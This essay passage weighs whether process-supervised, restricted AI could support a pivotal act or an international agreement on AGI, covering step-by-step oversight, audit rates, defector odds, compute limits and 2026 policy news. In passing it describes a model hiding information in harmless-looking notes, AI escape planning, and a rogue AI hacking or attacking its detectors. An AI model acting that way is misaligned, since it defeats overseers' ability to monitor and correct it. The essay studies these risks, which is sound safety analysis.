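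Farquhar and colleagues also consider letting a research team or a prediction market (where people bet on future events) rate a step when the overseer can't. This would let the AI use ideas that she doesn't understand, but she would have to trust the people doing the rating. In the loan test, traders might notice the hint about nationality in a summary and bet that the decision would score well, without saying why.

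An AI under this kind of supervision can still outperform its overseer, who may be better at rating steps than at finding them. A chess player, for example, may be better at comparing ten positions than at finding the best move among thousands. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the AI will do at least as well as an expert if the ratings correctly predict, for every available step, how well that expert would do from there. The proof shows that the tax is not infinite in principle, but it assumes the accurate ratings that Byrnes thinks an overseer can't provide.

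Evidence from earlier AI systems somewhat favours Byrnes. Ought acknowledges that developers in computer vision and language processing began with more structured systems, then replaced them with models trained as a whole on final results. The structured systems are much worse in those fields, and nobody knows how to make them competitive on the standard tests. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect structured systems to have a smaller disadvantage, or even an advantage, on tasks such as long-range forecasting and government policy, where developers have few results to train on.

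### Limiting the hidden reasoning

Ought's version addresses Byrnes's fear of hidden plans more directly than Karnofsky's version does, because each part of the system thinks only briefly before it produces something people can read. Byrnes says that if each spell of hidden thinking were short enough, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal but start to doubt that the AI could do much useful work.

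He doesn't know how much hidden thinking is too much. An hour with a large scratchpad and a stored copy of the internet worries him more than a single pass through GPT-4, which worries him more than a single pass through GPT-2. There may be an amount that is enough for good research but too little for planning an escape, though nobody has measured either threshold.

An AI can do a long piece of work in many short spells of thinking if it writes down its conclusions after each one. People could read the notes, and most engineering projects already work in a similar way. But the method fails if the important idea can't be broken into parts that make sense separately. It also fails if the AI learns to hide information in harmless-looking notes, as the model in the loan test did. Ratings that ignore final results remove the reward for hiding information, so the two versions would probably work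 better together than alone.

### Which parts of a pivotal task people could approve

Some steps towards stopping dangerous AI are much easier to judge in advance than others. The hypothetical steps below come from two plans, one to find secret data centres and one to build machines that melt GPUs.

| Proposed step | What the overseer has to know | Could she approve it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
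| Compare electricity records with a list of declared data centres | How much power data centres use | Yes |
| Buy satellite images of one region | What they cost and roughly what they could show | Yes, since little is lost if they are useless |
| Ask a particular official to order an inspection | The law and the politics of that country | Yes, with expert advice |
| Run an experiment to settle something the AI is unsure about | What the AI doesn't know, and whether the experiment is dangerous | Only if it is cheap and clearly harmless |
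| Change one part of a molecular machine | The whole design so far and chemistry that may be new | Only by repeating much of the work |
| Release machines that copy themselves | Everything they might do | No |

Most steps in the search for data centres use knowledge that some person already has, so the search fits the kind of pivotal task that people could do but are too slow to finish. An AI might check every country's electricity records in the time an analyst needs for one city, without taking any step as unexpected to experts as AlphaGo's move 37. But the most important steps are requests to governments, and an overseer who approves a request can't make a government agree to it.

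The machines are a much worse fit for step-by-step supervision. Yudkowsky's argument against checking a finished plan also applies to the plan's essential steps. If the overseer can't understand an essential step, she can either reject it and abandon the plan, or approve it on trust, in which case her rating no longer provides the protection it was meant to.

Dividing the work more finely won't always help. Farquhar and colleagues say that each step should be too small, by a safe margin, to do unacceptable damage by itself. A team can design a self-copying machine in thousands of small steps, but it can't release the first one a little at a time. Rating steps in advance is much better suited to reversible actions, such as a temporary ban on selling certain chips.

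A pivotal project would also need much more checking than the training requires. The audits in Karnofsky's scheme are meant to shape the AI's habits, so developers can rate a small sample of steps and let the rest go ahead. If they audit 1% of steps, a single disastrous step has a 99% chance of going ahead unseen. To prevent that, they would have to review every step that could cause serious harm, and the AI would lose much of its speed on those steps. A less careful developer that trains its AI on results can skip these reviews, so the careful project would have to finish before that developer does.

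## What happens when competitors do not restrict their systems

A developer that restricts its own AI protects people only from that AI. If a rival builds an unrestricted system, everybody faces the risk, including the careful developer's own customers. Restricted AI can therefore prevent a catastrophe only if it helps to stop the rivals or if every developer adopts it. Most of the plans so far take the first approach. The second requires competing companies and governments to agree, and any one of them can undo the agreement by withdrawing.

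Technical and political power can partly replace each other in a pivotal act. Someone with an aligned superintelligence could act without allies, and no AI would be needed if the whole world obeyed one ruler. Realistic plans use some of both, so the more a developer restricts its AI, the more it has to rely on politics.

### How much time the leaders' restraint buys

In item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Over time, groups with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build lethal AGI. If all the powerful developers held back together, he says, they would only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

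Nobody can yet test his estimate that five other developers will catch up with the first dangerous one within two years, but past releases show how quickly companies have caught up with a leading model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150 on it. For each of five other companies, the table gives the earliest model that Epoch lists with a score above 150.

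| Company | Model | Release date | Score | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 8.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 20 April 2026 | 150.2 | 8.4 |

Five companies passed GPT-5 in less than nine months. The scores are uncertain by several points, so one or two of the dates on which they passed it may be wrong, but two years looks like an overestimate of how long a lead lasts.

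Moonshot also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K2.6 and run it without Moonshot's permission. Epoch found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

The real gap may be longer than four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about eight points, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so a follower improving at that rate would need about that long to reach the current frontier. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, puts the gap on Epoch's index at three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, but warns that the index relies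 on simple test setups rather than the tools that developers train their models to use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap for hacking at six to seven months. None of these estimates is as long as a year.

Epoch's data also support Yudkowsky's point about computing power. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of the number used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

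All these gaps are between leaders and followers who can learn from them. Companies that are behind can copy published methods, hire people from the leaders and train their models on the leaders' outputs. If every leading company stopped at today's level, the followers would probably reach it within a year. They would then have to make further progress without anyone to copy and might slow down a lot, though nobody has measured how fast they would go.

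Item 4 is a good argument against relying on the leaders' restraint, but a much weaker one against a halt that also covers the followers, because most followers are companies with known addresses in countries whose governments could regulate them.

### One defector among ten

Suppose that ten developers are able to build a dangerous AI, and that all of them have promised to use only restricted systems. Each has a 5% chance per year of abandoning the promise, whatever the others do. These numbers are purely illustrative. The chance that all ten keep the promise for a year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one breaks it. Over three years the chance that at least one breaks it rises to 79%. For *n* developers, a yearly chance *p* and *t* years, the formula is

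1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

An agreement might reduce the chance that any one developer builds a dangerous system, either by punishing anyone who breaks it or by assuring each developer that the others are holding back too. Inspectors can reduce that chance further by catching a breach before it produces a dangerous system. Limits on chip sales reduce the number of developers able to build one, while open-weight models increase it.

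| Illustrative case | Developers | Yearly chance that each one gets away with a breach | At least one in a year | At least one in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 10 | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| An agreement with penalties | 10 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| The same agreement, with inspectors who catch 80% of breaches in time | 10 | 0.4% | 4% | 11% |
| Promises only, but chip controls leave three developers | 3 | 5% | 14% | 37% |
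| Promises only, and open models raise the number to fifty | 50 | 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Real developers don't decide independently. If a single event, such as a war or a change of government, would make all ten break their promises together and nothing else would, the chance of a breach within three years would be only 14%. But any breach would then produce ten unrestricted projects at once. Developers also watch each other, and the first breach gives the rest an excuse to follow.

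The chance that a developer breaks its promise is also unlikely to stay constant. Breaking it becomes more tempting as AI becomes more valuable, and cheaper as hardware improves. Long agreements are therefore very demanding. For an agreement among ten independent developers to have even odds of lasting 20 years, each developer's chance of breaking it could be only about 0.35% a year.

### Whether an agreement makes the act unnecessary

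Asking everyone to adopt restricted AI in order to carry out a pivotal act is somewhat circular. If every developer agreed and complied, nobody would build the unrestricted systems that the act is meant to stop.

One response to this problem is to count a lasting ban as the pivotal act. A pivotal act doesn't have to be a surprise or the work of a single laboratory, and a ban that worked would make as large a difference as melting the GPUs. Restricted AI would then only need to help the ban last. It could improve data centre security and help track chips. It could also speed up medical research, so that people would give up less while they waited.

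This answer works only if governments can start a ban without the AI's help. If a strong ban requires better inspection tools, and building those tools requires a strong ban, the plan can't begin. A weak ban might give people time to build the tools, which would make the ban stronger.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much an agreement should require. Building no powerful AI for a very long time would be safest, but countries would have to give up the most. Some researchers therefore favour process-based supervision, which makes an AI less useful because overseers may reject good steps they don't understand, but still leaves the developer with a valuable system. On this view, the main purpose of technical safety work is to reduce what countries must give up, because a country that can legally have most of the benefits has less reason to cheat.

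Others would go further and allow only AI that imitates people, with no advanced reinforcement learning. They point out that rich countries already give up a lot of economic growth by restricting immigration and house-building, but restricting AI could mean giving up much more. Open borders might double the world's output once over several decades, while standard economic models suggest that advanced AI could make growth at least ten times faster. A small country that broke the rules could have the world's largest economy within ten years.

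But advocates of a strict rule have a good point about enforcement. The permitted systems would only have to help the authorities find an illegal project before it was finished, which takes much less ability than competing with the finished system.

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for controlling AI. Only nine countries have them, although many more could afford them, partly because the strongest states have rewarded restraint and punished attempts to build a bomb. Controlling AI may not be much harder, but if one unrestricted AI could cause a global catastrophe, limiting such systems to nine countries would not be nearly enough. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from only a few places, but a thief can copy a trained model onto a hard drive.

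An agreement also needs a rule that inspectors can check. Under a ban on reinforcement learning, a developer could still get similar results by having a model write thousands of plans and keeping the ones another model scores highest. To catch this, inspectors would have to monitor almost everything anyone did with AI. A limit on model size is easier to check, since large models need a lot of chips and electricity.

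### Aguirre's limits

Anthony Aguirre proposes a limit of this kind in *Keep the Future Human*. Developers would have to account for the computing power they use. No training run could exceed 10²⁷ operations, and no AI system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a data centre would take about 116 days to reach the training limit.

Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also be liable for any harm their systems caused, even if they hadn't been careless. Systems weak in at least one of the three would be treated more leniently, and safety requirements would become stricter as risk increased. These rules would have little effect on AlphaFold, but they would give a company building a general agent strong financial reasons to make it narrower or keep a person in charge of it.

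Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is already half the training limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. If developers can match an older model with an eleventh of the computing power, as Moonshot may have done, a limit that stops AGI one year may allow it a few years later.

Aguirre argues that AGI would take power away from whoever built it. A government that believed this would restrict its own companies even if other governments did nothing, just as a country doesn't need a treaty to stop its citizens from storing explosives at home. Governments would then not have to trust each other. But a government that expects to keep control of AGI will not be persuaded, and will see a rival's restraint as an opportunity.

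Liability reaches fewer actors than the limits on computing power do. It works on a large company with assets in the country where the harm occurs, but not on a foreign military or on someone with a downloaded model and no money.

### Critch's case against acting alone

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that even planning a unilateral act is harmful. He made this argument in an earlier post and developed it in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A laboratory that intends to destroy its competitors' hardware gives them reason to fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they hurry to build AGI first. It also has to hire people willing to break into other companies and violate national borders. Critch says its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of these employees might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company. After years of preparation,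 the staff would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop them.

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that if the world lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. But he doesn't think it follows that the first laboratory to build AGI must stop the others itself. Before it has an AGI, it will probably have other systems that do surprising things. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He would even like humanity to have devices that can disable hardware in an emergency, provided that AI companies aren't the ones planning to build them.

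Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design, build or install part of it, so no single institution would have to impose it on the world. He says the example needs a lot more detail before anyone could call it adequate.

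Yudkowsky replied that the frightening parts are in the details. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether AI drones would kill leaders who resisted. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how drastic these measures are, and he thought Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague. Under the earlier post, he called an international system for disabling hardware obviously impossible. He challenged Critch to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, because that should be much easier.

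This challenge is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's approach. An engineer who commented on the earlier post argued that thinking of a solution is less than 1% of the work in a typical hardware project, and the rest is building, testing and fixing it. Ordinary electronic parts could take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and a factory for new kinds of machines would cost billions. If the engineer is right, a laboratory couldn't keep its pivotal act secret long enough to finish it, and a government would probably step in.

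Rob Bensinger objected mainly to discouraging discussion of pivotal acts. He argued that people should prepare for needing one even if the chance is only 10%. He also distinguished between a plan that is unlikely to cause harm and one after which harm from any source is unlikely. When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more damage. Similarly, a cautious project that adds more partners and procedures may do no harm itself and still be too slow to prevent a disaster. More steps also give a plan more places to fail.

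Another participant complained that looking for pivotal acts makes people overlook gradual changes, such as a process that leads 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. If it won over 20% of the remaining developers every year, about a third would still be unconvinced after five years, or three of the ten in the example above. That would be a great improvement in most areas of policy, but here one developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The process would have to end with a rule that binds the remaining developers.

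Bensinger and his opponent gave almost exactly opposite estimates, and neither showed a calculation. Bensinger estimated about a 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, it will be saved by processes. His opponent gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance.

According to another comment, supporters of a process have yet to describe a safe final state that many institutions could plausibly reach. I think this comes closest to the real disagreement. A pivotal act has an easily described final state, in which nobody else has the hardware to build AGI. The nearest equivalent for a process is probably an agreement to limit and inspect advanced chips. Such an agreement also suits restricted AI better than Critch's immune system does, because each institution can understand and check its own part of the work.

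### Narrow AI for defence

A tool that only reports weaknesses in software is better suited to defence than to attack. If it makes networks harder to break into, trained models also become harder to steal, which helps limit the number of dangerous developers.

Defenders have an advantage if they can use the best closed models. Open-weight models trail these by six to seven months in hacking ability, so defenders have about half a year to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model. But attackers can also use a repair to locate the weakness. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them in an update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click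 from the victim.

Finding weaknesses faster is therefore only part of a defence. Somebody also has to test each repair and install it on people's machines before an attacker can exploit the weakness. A hospital that takes a year to update its computers would get little benefit from a six-month lead.

### Narrow AI for checking agreements

Critch's immune system would have to recognise a rogue AI from its behaviour. Under his post, two commenters discussed whether that AI could simply hack the system that was looking for it. One of them, who works on hardware and software, sketched a way to make this difficult:

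1. Many separate computers inspect internet traffic, so that an attacker can't easily overwhelm them all.
2. Each computer can send only one fixed type of alert, through a simple device that can't transmit anything else.
3. A central computer with no connection to the internet receives the alerts.
4. Each inspecting computer also sends a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, so the central computer notices if one of them stops working.
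5. People look at the evidence behind each alert before they do anything about it.

An attacker who took over one of the inspecting computers could send a false alert or suppress a real one, but couldn't easily reach the central computer. The other commenter still saw no good way to detect the rogue AI. If the software is imprecise, it will either shut down many harmless computers or miss the AI. If it is precise, new kinds of AI will eventually get past it unless people keep updating it, and an AI could attack the people who write the updates.

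The engineer largely agreed and doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes a recognisable kind of behaviour. The system could fail without anyone hacking it.

Counting chips is a much easier task for narrow AI, because inspectors can check in person whether a chip is where its owner says it is. The software would only have to identify where the records don't match.

The count would have to be very accurate, though. Suppose the world has ten million advanced chips and inspectors lose track of 1% of them. If each of those 100,000 chips manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, together they could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in less than two days and reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ operations in about nine and a half months. A 1% error would be a serious problem if one owner had all the missing chips, but much less so if they were scattered among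 thousands of owners who couldn't connect them.

### What companies promised in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. That is a reasonable policy for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful, but if every developer adopted it, nobody would pause in a close race. By April 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on Epoch's index, so it isn't clear that any of them had a significant lead.

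A developer that restrains its systems loses less ground to competitors if they stop too. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work too. They would all resume only after somebody had studied the danger and put suitable precautions in place. Pausing could be voluntary, or a shared auditor or a law could enforce it. Competition law is an obstacle, because regulators may object when rival companies agree to hold back a product.

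According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to do the same.

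These executives were willing to let outsiders examine their work without waiting for everyone else, but none of them promised to slow down alone. They may want a collective limit but not trust the others to respect it, or they may want credit for caution while giving up little. Their statements alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The White House took a lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary, one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in outside auditors. Trump called it "self-policing". In October he created a Super Intelligence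 Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

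Auditors who can see what a company is training and are free to report it could help substantially by doing some of the work of the inspectors in the third row of the table above. But the companies have promised to monitor their systems, not to restrict them, so auditors would have no limits to enforce. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai didn't sign the accord. The accord is evidence that rivals will accept the same modest obligations at the same time, but it gives little indication of whether they would give up a profitable capability.

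### What the United States and China agreed

In September the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

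An alert channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it reduces the danger that one of them mistakes an accident for an attack. Shared testing methods could help if the countries later agreed on a limit, because they would need to measure the same thing in the same way.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a person should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without one.

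In this agreement, the two strongest competitors promise to keep AI non-agentic in one respect, by limiting its power to act. The agreement doesn't limit the AI's breadth, goals or planning, so a general could still ask a model for a plan of attack and approve it in a minute. The promise would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell from a missile launch how carefully somebody considered the decision. Both governments may have found the promise easy to make because neither wanted to hand such decisions to a machine.

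The United States and China kept competing over chips, which are much easier to verify. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

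If he is right about the chips, the restrictions may limit the number of capable developers for some years, as in the table's three-developer case. But the restrictions may make each remaining developer less willing to hold back. China has more reason to build its own chip industry, whose output American officials can't count, and the American government is telling the country's companies that national safety depends on staying ahead.
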